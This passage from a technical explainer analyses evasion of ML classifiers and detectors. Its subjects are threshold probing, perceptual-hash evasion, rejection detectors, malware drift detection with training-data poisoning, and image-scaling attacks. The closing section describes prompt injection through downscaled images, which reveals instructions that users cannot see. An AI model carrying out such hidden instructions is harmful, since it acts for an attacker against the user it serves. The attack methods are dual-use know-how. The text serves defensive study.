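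Operators usually derive τ from a target false acceptance rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. They score many such pairs and set τ so that only the target share of scores reaches it. Suppose impostor scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and genuine scores with mean 5, both with standard deviation 1. The last two columns show how often the system accepts an impostor after an attack raises the score by 2 or 4.

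| Target false acceptance rate | Threshold τ | Honest users rejected | Impostors accepted, score raised by 2 | Impostors accepted, score raised by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.4% | 37% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 2.8% | 14% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 10% | 4% | 61% |

The target rate applies only to strangers who don't try to deceive the system. At a target of 0.1%, the system accepts one such stranger in a thousand, but it also accepts 82% of impostors who can raise their score by 4. Lowering the target from 1% to 0.01% blocks most of the weaker attacks, but at 0.01% the stronger attack still succeeds more than half the time and the system rejects one honest user in ten.

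Keeping the threshold τ secret adds little protection if the system reveals scores and decisions, because each decision shows whether the score is below the threshold. An attacker who can produce recordings with chosen scores can halve the range of possible thresholds with each submission by testing its midpoint. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten submissions narrow the range to about 0.001.

The scores of real recordings are harder to control, but attackers can still use them to estimate the threshold. In *Who is Real Bob?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked speaker-recognition systems that reveal scores and decisions but not the threshold τ. Their method raises the score of a rejected recording in steps until the system accepts it, then uses the accepted score as an estimate of τ. The estimate helps the attacker choose a target score, because a target below the threshold fails and one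 far above it requires more distortion than necessary. They reported a 99% success rate for targeted attacks on open-source and commercial systems.

### Matching altered images

Perceptual hashing reduces an image to a short fingerprint that should change little when someone crops or compresses the image. A system can compare the fingerprint with those of known prohibited images and flag the image if the number of differing bits is at or below a threshold. A larger threshold catches copies that have been altered more heavily, but it also flags more unrelated images.

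In an idealised case, a system compares each image's 64-bit fingerprint with a list of 100,000 others, and the fingerprints of unrelated images agree only by chance, as if each bit were a coin toss. Of every million innocent images, the system wrongly flags about 28 with a threshold of 8 differing bits, 22,600 with 12 bits, and 980,000 with 16 bits. The number rises quickly because each extra bit allows many more possible fingerprints to count as a match, and each image is compared with all 100,000 on the list.

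Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, studied systems that scan images on users' devices. They estimated that thresholds large enough to make evasion harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day. That makes loosening the threshold an impractical defense against deliberately altered images.

### Hiding the score

Hiding a classifier's scores, which could help an attacker find the threshold, did not prevent evasion in tests by Dang and colleagues. Their attack saw only decisions, yet it evaded detection more often than an earlier attack that used scores. At a PDFRATE threshold of 0.35, it succeeded with 35% of files, against 26% for the score-based attack. When they lowered Hidost's threshold from 0 to −0.75, it succeeded with 62%, against 50%.

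Their attack made random changes to a file and counted how many it took before the detector accepted the file, and how many before the file stopped being malicious. It used these counts in place of the missing score. Files that the detector accepted relatively early were promising starting points. The comparison shows that hiding scores is not enough to stop evasion. It doesn't prove that scores are useless to an attacker, because the two attacks searched differently and only one used the second count. At Hidost's default threshold, the attack without scores took about five minutes per file on average.

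*Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) gives a cleaner comparison because it ran the same search with and without scores. The attack added material from harmless programs to malicious ones, with a penalty for larger additions. With 500 queries and a moderate penalty, one version reduced a decision-tree detector's detection rate to 33% when scores were available, adding 413 KB on average, and to 30% without scores, adding 661 KB. Another version reduced it to 22% with scores, adding 643 KB, and to 21% without them, adding 830 KB.

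Hiding the score made the successful files 30% to 60% larger but didn't reduce the number that evaded detection. Against MalConv, it didn't consistently make them larger. An attacker who saw scores could also evade detection more often by adding more data, and adding 1,227 KB lowered the detection rate to 14%. The thresholds in this test produced false positive rates of 3.9% for the decision trees and 3.5% for MalConv, higher than in the 2021 and 2026 tests.

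Returning only decisions also hurts honest users. A company that buys a detection service can't choose its own threshold without scores, and its staff can't review the most suspicious files first. The operator could give scores only to trusted customers, but an attacker might pose as one.

### Randomising close decisions

Dang and colleagues also proposed randomly reversing some decisions when a score is close to the threshold, but they did not test this. They expected little loss of accuracy because most unaltered files score far from the threshold.

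The normal-distribution example supports that expectation. If the threshold is 2.33 and the system reverses one in five decisions on scores within 0.25 of it, the false positive rate rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, and detection without an attack stays near 75%. The harm to honest users is mostly inconsistency, because the system may accept a borderline file one day and reject it the next.

The attacker also needs little extra effort. Submitting a file nine times and taking the majority answer gives the correct side of the threshold 98% of the time. This can multiply the number of queries by nine, but only for scores inside the narrow band. Randomness also helps the attacker, because a malicious file that scores just above the threshold now passes one time in five. If the attacker submits it ten times, there is an 89% chance that at least one copy gets through.

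The operator could use a secret key to derive the random choice from the file itself, so that submitting the same file again always gives the same answer. The attacker can still get a new choice by changing a byte that doesn't affect the program.

An attacker who wants to be sure of passing can instead push the score below the whole band. In the earlier linear example with 784 pixels, this takes only 0.006 more change per pixel. Many attackers wouldn't bother, because a file just below 2.33 already passes four times out of five. Lowering the threshold to a fixed 2.08 would stop all such files until the attacker adjusted, but would raise the false positive rate to 1.9%.

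## Does refusing suspicious inputs help?

So far the pipeline has had to decide about every input, however close its score was to τ. A pipeline can also decline to decide. It computes a suspicion score s(x), a number that should be high for altered inputs, and compares it with a rejection threshold κ:

refuse x if s(x) > κ; otherwise flag x if g(t(x)) ≥ τ

A website might send a refused photograph to a moderator, and a phone that refuses a face might ask for a passcode. If a malware filter let refused files through, attackers could get malware past it either by having the file classified as safe or by having it refused.

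Operators can set κ from clean inputs alone, much as verification systems set τ from a target false acceptance rate. To refuse 5% of clean images, an operator scores 10,000 of them and sets κ to the 9,500th-lowest score. The operator doesn't have to predict the attack, but this method fixes only how often the pipeline refuses honest users' images. The share of attacks it refuses depends on the attacker, who now needs an input that the model gets wrong and that scores no higher than κ.

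### Comparing an image with simplified copies

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a suspicion score on the idea that simplifying a clean image should barely change the model's output, while simplifying an adversarial example may undo the attack. Their detector works as follows:

1. Classify the original image, which gives a probability for each class.
2. Reduce the number of colour levels and classify the result. For i bits, multiply each pixel value by 2ⁱ − 1, round to a whole number and divide by 2ⁱ − 1 again. One bit turns every grey pixel black or white.
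3. Replace each pixel of the original with the median of its neighbours, which erases isolated altered pixels, and classify that copy too.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and those of the original. The sum runs from 0, for identical outputs, to 2, for complete certainty about two different classes.
5. Refuse the image if the largest sum exceeds κ.

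Suppose the model gives an image probabilities of 0.05 for "cat", 0.90 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox". The copy with fewer colours gets 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, a difference of 0.10. The smoothed copy gets 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, a difference of 1.60. The suspicion score is the larger difference, 1.60.

Xu and colleagues used half of their data to choose a threshold κ that at most 5% of clean images exceeded, then tested on the other half. For colour images, they added a third kind of copy, made by averaging similar patches.

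| Dataset | Rejection threshold κ | Clean images refused | Successful adversarial examples refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 3.98% | 98.15% |
| CIFAR10 | 1.1402 | 4.93% | 84.53% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 8.33% | 85.94% |

The eleven attacks in this test were not designed to evade the detector, and refusal rates for individual attacks often differed widely from the averages. On CIFAR10, the detector refused every successful image from an ℓ2 attack by Carlini and Wagner, a slow method that finds very small changes, but only 21% of those from FGSM, the simplest attack.

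A large κ can let adversarial images through. MNIST digits are almost black and white already, so simplifying them changes little and κ can be tiny. On CIFAR10, smoothing alone reduced the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%, so κ has to be high enough to allow large disagreements. With two classes, an altered image with a 0.78 probability of "dog" would pass even if the smoothed copy got only 0.22, because the difference of 1.12 is below κ, so the attacker wouldn't need to fool the model on the smoothed copy.

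### Attackers who know about the copies

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed attacks for an earlier version of this detector. Rounding leaves no usable gradient, so they searched using the model without rounding, checked after each step whether the rounded image also fooled the model, and restarted from many random points. (BPDA, a later technique, uses a smooth approximation of the rounding instead.) Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the changes to the images.

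| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colours only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing only | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Smoothing did not force the attacker to make a larger change to the input. The combined detector roughly tripled the size of the change needed, but on CIFAR10 a change of 0.601 is still equivalent to shifting every value by only about 0.011, or less than three grey levels out of 255. On MNIST the equivalent shift is 0.17, which a person could see.

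Even these sizes may overstate how much an attack needs to change an image. An image that passes the combined detector must keep nearly the same output after rounding. Yet on CIFAR10, the attack on rounding alone produced larger changes than the attack on the full detector, so it probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

The altered CIFAR10 images had an average suspicion score of 0.168, below the 0.225 of the clean originals. Lowering κ enough to stop the attack would therefore have meant refusing many clean images as well.

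Xu and colleagues responded by testing the attack on their final MNIST detector, which had a κ of 0.0029. He and colleagues had attacked a version with a κ of 0.3076. The attack's success rate fell to 68%, or to 44% and 24% when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong digit. Xu and colleagues also objected that many of the altered digits looked obviously strange. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time.

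That last figure is weak evidence because the attack minimises the ℓ2 size of its changes, which Xu and colleagues clipped to fit a per-pixel limit. An attack such as PGD, which searches within that limit from the start, would be a fairer test. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger settings of existing attacks readily got past the combined detector with minimal visual distortion.

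Xu and colleagues also tried randomly varying the cut-off between black and white, which reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimised against three cut-offs at once raised it to 47%, though with larger changes to the images.

Combining unrelated detectors did not help much either. He et al. combined three and refused an image if any of them flagged it. On CIFAR10, this raised the ℓ2 change needed for a successful attack from 0.11 to 0.18. Images built to fool one detector often fooled another, in one pairing 96% of the time. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and concluded that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them.

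### When attacks are rare

Even a detector that attackers know nothing about can wrongly refuse clean images. Xu and colleagues tested on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. In such a mixture, if a detector refuses 5% of clean images and 85% of adversarial ones, about 94% of the images it refuses are adversarial.

A real service might receive 100 attacks among a million inputs. The same detector would refuse 85 of the attacks and 49,995 clean inputs, so only one refusal in 589 would be correct. If a moderator spent 30 seconds on each refusal, reviewing them all would take 417 hours.

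Raising κ reduces the workload but lets more attacks through. In a comparison with another detector, Xu and colleagues set κ so that their detector refused 1.28% of clean CIFAR10 images, and detection fell to 62%. Among the million inputs, that means 62 correct refusals and about 12,800 wrong ones. To catch 85 attacks and have half of its refusals be correct, the detector could refuse only about one clean input in 11,800. Xu and colleagues had roughly 500 clean test images per dataset, too few to measure a rate that low.

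An operator can learn more from a series of refusals than from a single one. On CIFAR10, the detector refused 22% of altered images that had failed to fool the model, compared with 4.93% of clean ones. If those rates held over 1,000 submissions, an attacker would receive about 220 refusals and an honest user about 49, a gap that could lead the operator to investigate the attacker's account. This works best against attacks that need many queries, though an attacker with many accounts could spread the queries across them.

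### Confidence as a warning sign

The pipeline can instead refuse an input whenever the model's highest class probability is low, which takes less compute because it needs no copies. Adversarial examples that barely cross a decision boundary have low confidence, but an attacker can evade this check too by pushing an example well past the boundary.

Neural networks are often more confident about altered images than about clean ones. Xu and colleagues measured an average confidence of 75% on clean ImageNet photographs and 99.7% on photographs altered by a repeated form of FGSM. On CIFAR10, the figures were 92% for clean images and 98% for images altered by one of the Carlini–Wagner attacks. In these cases, refusing low-confidence inputs would mostly reject clean images.

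*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) changes the model so that its confidence is more useful for deciding which inputs to refuse. Ordinary adversarial training uses attacked images to teach a network to be confident about the correct class everywhere within the attack budget. The network learns nothing about larger changes, so an attacker can often find a confident mistake just outside that budget.

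Their method, CCAT, instead teaches the network to become unsure as an image moves away from the original. During training, an attack looks for the change δ that gives some wrong class the highest probability. The network then learns to output a mixture, with weight λ on the correct class and weight 1 − λ spread equally over all classes:

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

With ρ = 10, the value used in the experiments, λ falls quickly as the change to the image grows. A change of one-tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35, so with ten classes the target for the correct class is 0.41. At half the budget, λ is 0.001 and the target is almost the same for every class. Half of each training batch is clean images, on which the network learns to stay confident.

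Stutz and colleagues set κ to refuse at most 1% of correctly classified clean images, and chose the other models' rejection thresholds the same way. Their attacks on all the models included maximising confidence in a wrong class. The table shows the share of wrong decisions among images that get past the rejection threshold. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
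|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, no attack | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ budget 0.03 | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ budget 0.06 | 100% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 budget 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR10, no attack | 7.4% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ budget 0.03 | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ budget 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR10, ℓ2 budget 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

The rejection threshold did almost nothing to protect an ordinary network. CCAT made fewer mistakes on clean images than adversarial training did, and it seems to have been much more robust to ℓ2 attacks, which neither method used in training. On CIFAR10, it was little or no better than adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks.

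However, the ℓ2 results must understate CCAT's error rate. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 0.03 gives an ℓ2 size of only 1.66, so an ℓ2 budget of 2 permits every change that the ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 permits, and more. The error rate should therefore be at least about as high under the ℓ2 budget, but for CCAT it was lower on both datasets. The ℓ2 attacks must have missed adversarial examples that the ℓ∞ attacks found, so CCAT's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table.

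Stutz and colleagues noticed that CCAT was hard to attack thoroughly. On SVHN, the best single attack caused a 23.6% error rate, but taking the worst result for each image over 84 attack runs raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the error rate rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. They took this as a sign that CCAT is harder to attack, but it also means that a better attack might raise CCAT's error rate further.

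### What a strong detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, refusing altered images instead of classifying them correctly lets a defense withstand changes at most twice as large.

A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and either refuses or correctly classifies every image within ε of x. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never refuses. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier runs the detector and returns the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image.

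The classifier is correct whenever the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2:

- The search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
- Anything the search finds lies within ε/2 of x̂, which lies within ε/2 of x, so it is at most ε from x.
- The detector never accepts an image that close to x with a wrong label, so the label must be correct.

Suppose an image is represented by a single number, x = 0.50, and ε = 0.10. The detector labels inputs from 0.48 to 0.52 "cat", refuses all others from 0.40 to 0.60, and labels inputs above 0.60 "dog". An attacker moves x to 0.55, which the detector refuses. The classifier then searches within ε/2 of that value, from 0.50 to 0.60, where the only accepted inputs are labeled "cat", so it returns "cat". If the attacker had moved x to 0.57, the classifier would have searched from 0.52 to 0.62 and might have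 returned "dog".

Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it refuses every input within ε/2 of a point it labels differently. This detector may refuse more clean images, because it accepts only those on which the classifier is robust.

Tramèr used the result to check published claims. One CIFAR10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30%. The claims for 12 of 14 detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any known. For feature squeezing on ImageNet, the implied robust accuracy was 67%, compared with 54% for the best known classifier. Most of the detectors' developers had tested them only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector.

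Another of the 12 scores an image by how far its internal features are from those of clean images. Its reported results imply at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 20/255 (about 0.078). Stutz and colleagues attacked the same kind of detector with a budget of 0.03, less than half as large, and measured an error rate of 94.1%.

The classifier in the proof may be impossible to run, because searching every image within ε/2 is an intractable optimisation problem with a neural network. A detector's developers could therefore accept the implication and argue that a very slow classifier might well be more robust than the fast ones people have built. The proof also does not show that any particular detector fails, or that robust detection is impossible.

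Tramèr doubts this, because robust classification seems to be limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR10's training images but fails on new ones, and the slow classifier uses no more training data than the detector. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees are also consistent with the factor of two. On CIFAR10, a classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separate detector had 37% at 8/255.

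Passing Tramèr's check is not evidence that a claim is true. CCAT's ℓ2 result on CIFAR10 implies that a classifier exists with about 48% robust accuracy at a budget of 1. This is plausible because the best known classifiers reached 66% at a budget of 0.85 and 36% at 1.35, but the ℓ2 result is still too optimistic.

### Drift detectors and malware

The proof also requires distance to be the same in both directions, so it doesn't directly cover malware when attackers can add material but not remove it. Because malware changes over time, malware classifiers often work alongside a drift detector, which looks for files unlike the training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked the classifier and detector together in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (August 2026).

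In this set-up, analysts inspect the files with the most drift, usually the top 500, and block any malware among them. The rejection threshold is thus the drift score of the 500th file. In a test month with 6,212 Windows files, the 500 made up 8% of the total. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the file harmless and it was not among the 500 inspected.

The attackers knew a tenth of the training data and trained substitute models on it. They then computed a single change to apply to every malicious file, and could only increase features, such as file size. Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. On the Windows files, the success rate rose from 78% to 98% to 100% as the limit on the change rose from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1.

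Adding a drift detector called CADE changed this pattern. CADE compresses each file's features into a few numbers and measures how far they are from the centre of the nearest class. Very large changes produced feature values unlike any in the training data, so CADE ranked the files as suspicious and the combined success rate fell.

Transcendent, the other drift detector, relies on distance from a decision boundary, so it doesn't flag a file that is far over on the harmless side, however strange the file is. Attacks that aimed for a confident "harmless" verdict therefore worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. Confidence fails as a warning sign for images for much the same reason.

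Yang and colleagues also tested an attack that poisons the training data. The attacker adds the same change to harmless files and gets them into the next training set with correct labels. The retrained classifier then associates the change with harmless software. One hundred such files could be enough to make every malicious file with that change pass the classifier. Against the drift detectors that compress files, adding more poisoned files sometimes reduced the combined success rate. Because the compression has to keep the poisoned files distinguishable from one another, it pushes files with the attacker's change away from the harmless centre as the number of poisoned files grows.

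These results show that a drift detector can catch attackers who carelessly make large changes. They don't show that larger budgets make evasion harder, because an attacker who may make a large change can always make a smaller one. Each attack also targeted a substitute for either the classifier or the compression model, not both, whereas He and colleagues had optimised against the parts of a detector together. An attacker could also fill a fixed review queue with 500 harmless but very strange files, leaving the real malware unexamined, but the study did not test this.

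## How can a preprocessing step open a new way to attack?

In the rounding example, preprocessing made image B vulnerable although the model and the threshold stayed the same. Resizing can do far more damage, because it can replace the whole picture. El lado del mal's *Prompt Injection con Advesarial Preprocesing Attacks en Imágenes usando Anamorpher* (2026), a Spanish security blog post, gives an example in which a person sees a flock of sheep but the model receives a white wolf. A perfect classifier would correctly label the image it received as a wolf. Moving the decision threshold wouldn't help, because the image would get the same score as a real photograph of a wolf.

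### How an image changes when it shrinks

Xiao and colleagues described this image-scaling attack in 2019. A year later, Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out why it succeeds. The attacker starts with a source image S and a target image T, and looks for an altered image A that meets two objectives:

- When the pipeline shrinks A, the result matches T.
- At full size, A looks like S to a person.

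Without the second objective the task would be trivial, since the attacker could simply submit T. To meet both, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that still produces the target:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ε limits the mismatch with T, not the change to the source image. Each pixel of the smaller image is a weighted sum of original pixels with fixed weights, so standard optimisation software can solve the problem. The attacker needs no access to the model, its gradients or its training data. Knowing the scaling algorithm and the output size is enough, and queries can reveal these.

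### Which pixels count

To compute each pixel of the smaller image, the software places a window, or kernel, over the original and takes a weighted average of the pixels inside. It then moves the window to compute the next pixel. The kernel width σ is the size of the window in pixels. The scaling ratio β is the original size divided by the new size, which is also the distance the window moves each time. If β is larger than σ, the window skips some pixels. Quiring and colleagues illustrate this with a row of nine pixels and a kernel of width 2. The third and fourth pixels form the first output pixel and the seventh alone forms the second, so the other six can have any value without changing the output.

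They bound the share r of pixels that count by

r ≤ (σₕσᵥ) / (βₕβᵥ)

where h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. Suppose the software shrinks an image from 896×896 pixels to 224×224, so β is 4 in both directions. Nearest-neighbour scaling has a kernel width of 1, and only one pixel in sixteen counts. Bilinear scaling with a fixed width of 2 uses at most 4/16, or one pixel in four. Bicubic scaling with a fixed width of 4 can use them all, although pixels near the edge of the window get little weight.

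The attacker can lower these shares by submitting a larger image. At 2,240×2,240 pixels, β is 10, and the bounds fall to 1%, 4% and 16%. The true share can also be smaller than the bound. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, bilinear scaling in two common libraries behaves like nearest-neighbour scaling when the ratio is an odd whole number, because one pixel in each window then gets all the weight. Shrinking an image from 672×672 pixels to 224×224 this way uses one pixel in nine, while the bound is four in nine.

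Suppose a block of sixteen pixels, each with brightness 0.9, is scaled down to a single pixel. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one of the sixteen and ignores the rest. If an attacker darkens that one pixel to 0.1, the output drops from 0.9 to 0.1, but the average brightness of the block falls only to 0.85, so a person looking at the large image would hardly notice. If the software averages all sixteen pixels instead, the same change lowers the output only to 0.85. To lower it to 0.1, the attacker would have to darken the whole block, which a person would see.

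This averaging is called area scaling. The table gives the kernel widths that Quiring and colleagues (2020) found in the source code of three widely used libraries.

| Algorithm | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

Pillow's windows grow with the scaling ratio β, except in nearest-neighbour scaling. At β = 4, its bilinear window is eight pixels wide and overlaps neighbouring windows, so a change intended for one output pixel also affects the ones beside it.

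Bilinear scaling was the default in TensorFlow, PyTorch (which used Pillow) and Caffe (which used OpenCV), but only the TensorFlow and Caffe versions skipped pixels. Programs that called Pillow directly got nearest-neighbour scaling by default. The 2023 detection study still treated nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow as vulnerable, along with nearest-neighbour scaling in Pillow. In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reported that libraries still differed in how they smooth an image before shrinking it. Because implementations differ and defaults can change between versions, the name of an algorithm is not enough to tell whether a pipeline is vulnerable.

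### Tests on photographs and people

Quiring and colleagues paired 600 ImageNet photographs with random targets of a different class, using scaling ratios from 2 to 10. To test the first objective, they ran VGG19 on the shrunken image and the target, and counted a success when the two sets of top five predictions shared a class. The attack succeeded for 87% of pairs against Pillow's bilinear scaling and for nearly all pairs against the other combinations of library and algorithm, except those using area scaling.

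For the second objective, 36 people looked at altered images and said which of three classes they could see: the source, the hidden target or something unrelated. An attack counted as hidden only if the person named the source alone. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attacks stayed hidden once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, the participants always spotted the target.

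The researchers then designed attacks for the algorithms that had resisted the earlier ones. Against Pillow, they let the attacker change two pixels freely and the rest by at most 10 grey levels, to keep the traces faint. This produced the target for none of 120 pairs with bilinear scaling and for one with bicubic, where the target was plainly visible. Against area scaling, they tried one attack that spread the change over each block and another that concentrated it in as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the target but largely overwrote the source. The second attack usually had to change about half of all pixels, and never fewer than 28%. Choosing source images that already resembled the target didn't solve the overwriting problem for either attack.

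Area scaling leaves faint traces of the attack in the smaller image, and these can still cause a wrong answer, though not the one the attacker wanted. Quiring and colleagues also built a filter that repairs the image before scaling. It finds the pixels that the scaling algorithm will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbours, excluding neighbours that the algorithm will also use. At β = 4, the filter takes the median from an 8×8 pixel window. After filtering, none of the previously successful attack images produced the target class, and VGG19 returned its original prediction for the source image in 99.6% to 100% of cases. On unaltered images, the filter preserved 98.9% to 99.6% of predictions. A faster filter, which copies a random neighbour instead of computing the median, recovered only 88% to 98% of predictions.

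To defeat the median filter, an attacker has to change the neighbouring pixels too. The filter worked until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and changing 20% already left clear traces.

These conclusions depend on someone noticing the traces. The participants knew which classes to look for, so a busy moderator would probably miss more. Some attackers may not care about traces. For example, someone who wants to publish a prohibited photograph needs the model to receive a harmless picture and viewers to recognise the prohibited one, even if it contains a faint trace of another image. Against Pillow, the attack usually controlled what the model received, and it failed only because people could see the hidden target.

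### Hiding a small change instead of a picture

In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) used a hard-label attack to search for the kind of small change that fools a model even without scaling, rather than to swap one picture for another. They put most of the change into the pixels that the scaling algorithm uses. They drew the attack's random test changes at the size of the model's input and then translated them back to the larger image, so that few queries tested changes that scaling would discard.

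They tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 672×672 pixels on a pipeline that shrank each one to 224×224 with OpenCV's bilinear scaling, then classified it with a ResNet-50 model. The larger image has nine times as many pixels, so they divided the ℓ2 size of its changes by 3 to make the figures comparable. The table shows results after 20,000 queries with the HopSkipJump attack.

| What the attack targeted | Defence | Median size of change | Success with a budget of 1.0 |
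|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | None | 0.94 | 53% |
| Whole pipeline, all pixels alike | None | 0.82 | 60% |
| Whole pipeline, pixels that count | None | 0.28 | 90% |
| Whole pipeline, pixels that count | Median filter | 2.31 | 34% |
| Same, adapted to the median | Median filter | 0.68 | 67% |

Submitting larger images made little difference until the attack took account of which pixels affect the scaled image. The change needed for the attack to succeed then fell to less than a third of its previous size. On photographs of faces, it fell from 3.58 to 1.17 with a scaling ratio of 3 and to 0.70 with a ratio of 5. These reductions, by factors of 3.1 and 5.1, are close to the scaling ratios, as one would expect if the model's input must change as much as before but the attacker can confine the change to one pixel per block. The advantage exists only for measures such as the ℓ2 norm, which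 add up changes over the image. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each pixel that affects the scaled image must still change by the full amount.

Most of the median filter's apparent protection in the fourth row came from the attacker's search getting stuck. In that row, the attacker needed more than twice the change required to attack the model directly. When an attacker raises one pixel step by step, the median of its window soon stops changing, so further steps enlarge the change without affecting the model's input. Gao and colleagues replaced the median with a weighted average when estimating the direction of the attack, but kept the real filter in the pipeline they attacked. The change needed fell from 2.31 to 0.68, less than an attack on the model alone needs. Much of the filter's apparent protection was therefore gradient masking, here against an attacker who had to estimate gradients.

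The same median filter can restore nearly every prediction in one study and leave a pipeline easier to attack than the bare model in another, depending on the size of the change the attacker wants. Suppose seven pixels in a window have the values 0.40, 0.45, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.60 and 0.70, with a median of 0.50. To insert an unrelated picture, the attacker might need a median of 0.90, which requires raising four of the pixels to 0.90, a total change of 1.29. To insert a slight change that exploits the model's own weakness, a median of 0.52 might be enough, which requires only raising the pixels at 0.50 and 0.51 to 0.52, a total change of 0.03. Moving the plain average of the seven pixels by the same 0.02 would take a total change of 0.14, so small changes are easier to make through a median than through an average.

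Both findings are therefore correct. Quiring and colleagues showed that the filter stops an attacker from substituting another picture without visible damage, but Gao and colleagues showed that an attacker can still hide a small adversarial change more easily than by attacking the model alone.

Gao and colleagues' attacks got past four of five scaling defences. Three of these compared an image with a shrunken and re-enlarged copy, compared it with a filtered copy, or looked for unusual peaks in its frequencies. All three rely on the hidden content being large, and the attacks' changes were too small to stand out from the variation among clean images. The fifth defence, a random filter, withstood the attacks, even when Gao and colleagues used PGD with full access to the pipeline. Averaged over its random choices, this filter weights every pixel in a window equally, as area scaling does, so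 an attacker can't exploit pixels with extra influence on the scaled image. However, the filter lowers accuracy, as Quiring and colleagues had measured.

Gao and colleagues recommend using scaling algorithms that are robust by design rather than adding filters in front of a vulnerable one. Switching algorithms may mean changing libraries, losing some accuracy or retraining the model. It also doesn't fix the model's own weaknesses, and 53% of attacks still succeed without the scaling advantage (first row of the table).

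A commercial image-analysis service from Tencent had the same problem. With 3,000 queries per image at a cost of $1.18, the scaling-aware attack succeeded on 52% of images within an ℓ2 budget of 2, compared with 22% for the ordinary attack. The test covered only 100 images, but the gap is wide.

### Detecting scaled attacks

Robust scaling removes an attack without reporting it, but an operator may want to know that someone is attacking, or may need to check training images for hidden content. The 2023 detection study therefore compared methods for detecting attacks, with rejection thresholds chosen to flag about 1% of clean images.

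An attacker who replaces the whole picture changes pixels at regular intervals. This produces peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves. The best detector measured how close the strongest peaks were to the predicted places, and it separated clean from altered images perfectly across seven combinations of library and algorithm. An earlier method that counted peaks did no better than guessing, because ordinary photographs have peaks too. Cleaning the image with the median filter and measuring how much it changed gave 99.8% accuracy. The test included only about 290 clean images, so even a detector that raised no false alarms in it could wrongly flag up to about 1% of clean images in general.

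Small alterations were harder to find. When the attacker hid only a patch of about 225 pixels, of the kind used to plant a secret trigger in training data, the best frequency method reached 90% accuracy and the best method that compared pixels reached 76%. The tests used equal numbers of clean and altered images, so with false positive rates near 1%, the methods caught about 81% and 54% of the altered images.

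The ranking reversed when attackers knew about the detector. The frequency methods failed, while the pixel comparisons remained robust, so the study recommends using both. The faintest whole-image change it tested was a target blended in at 30% strength. That is far larger than the changes in Gao and colleagues' attack, so the high detection rates may not apply to that attack.

### Instructions that the user has not seen

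An AI assistant that receives the wrong picture may carry out instructions written in it, whereas a classifier would give a wrong label. In 2025, Trail of Bits showed that when deployed assistants downscaled an image, text that a person could not see at full size could become legible to the model. Hiding instructions this way is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an assistant processes for someone else.

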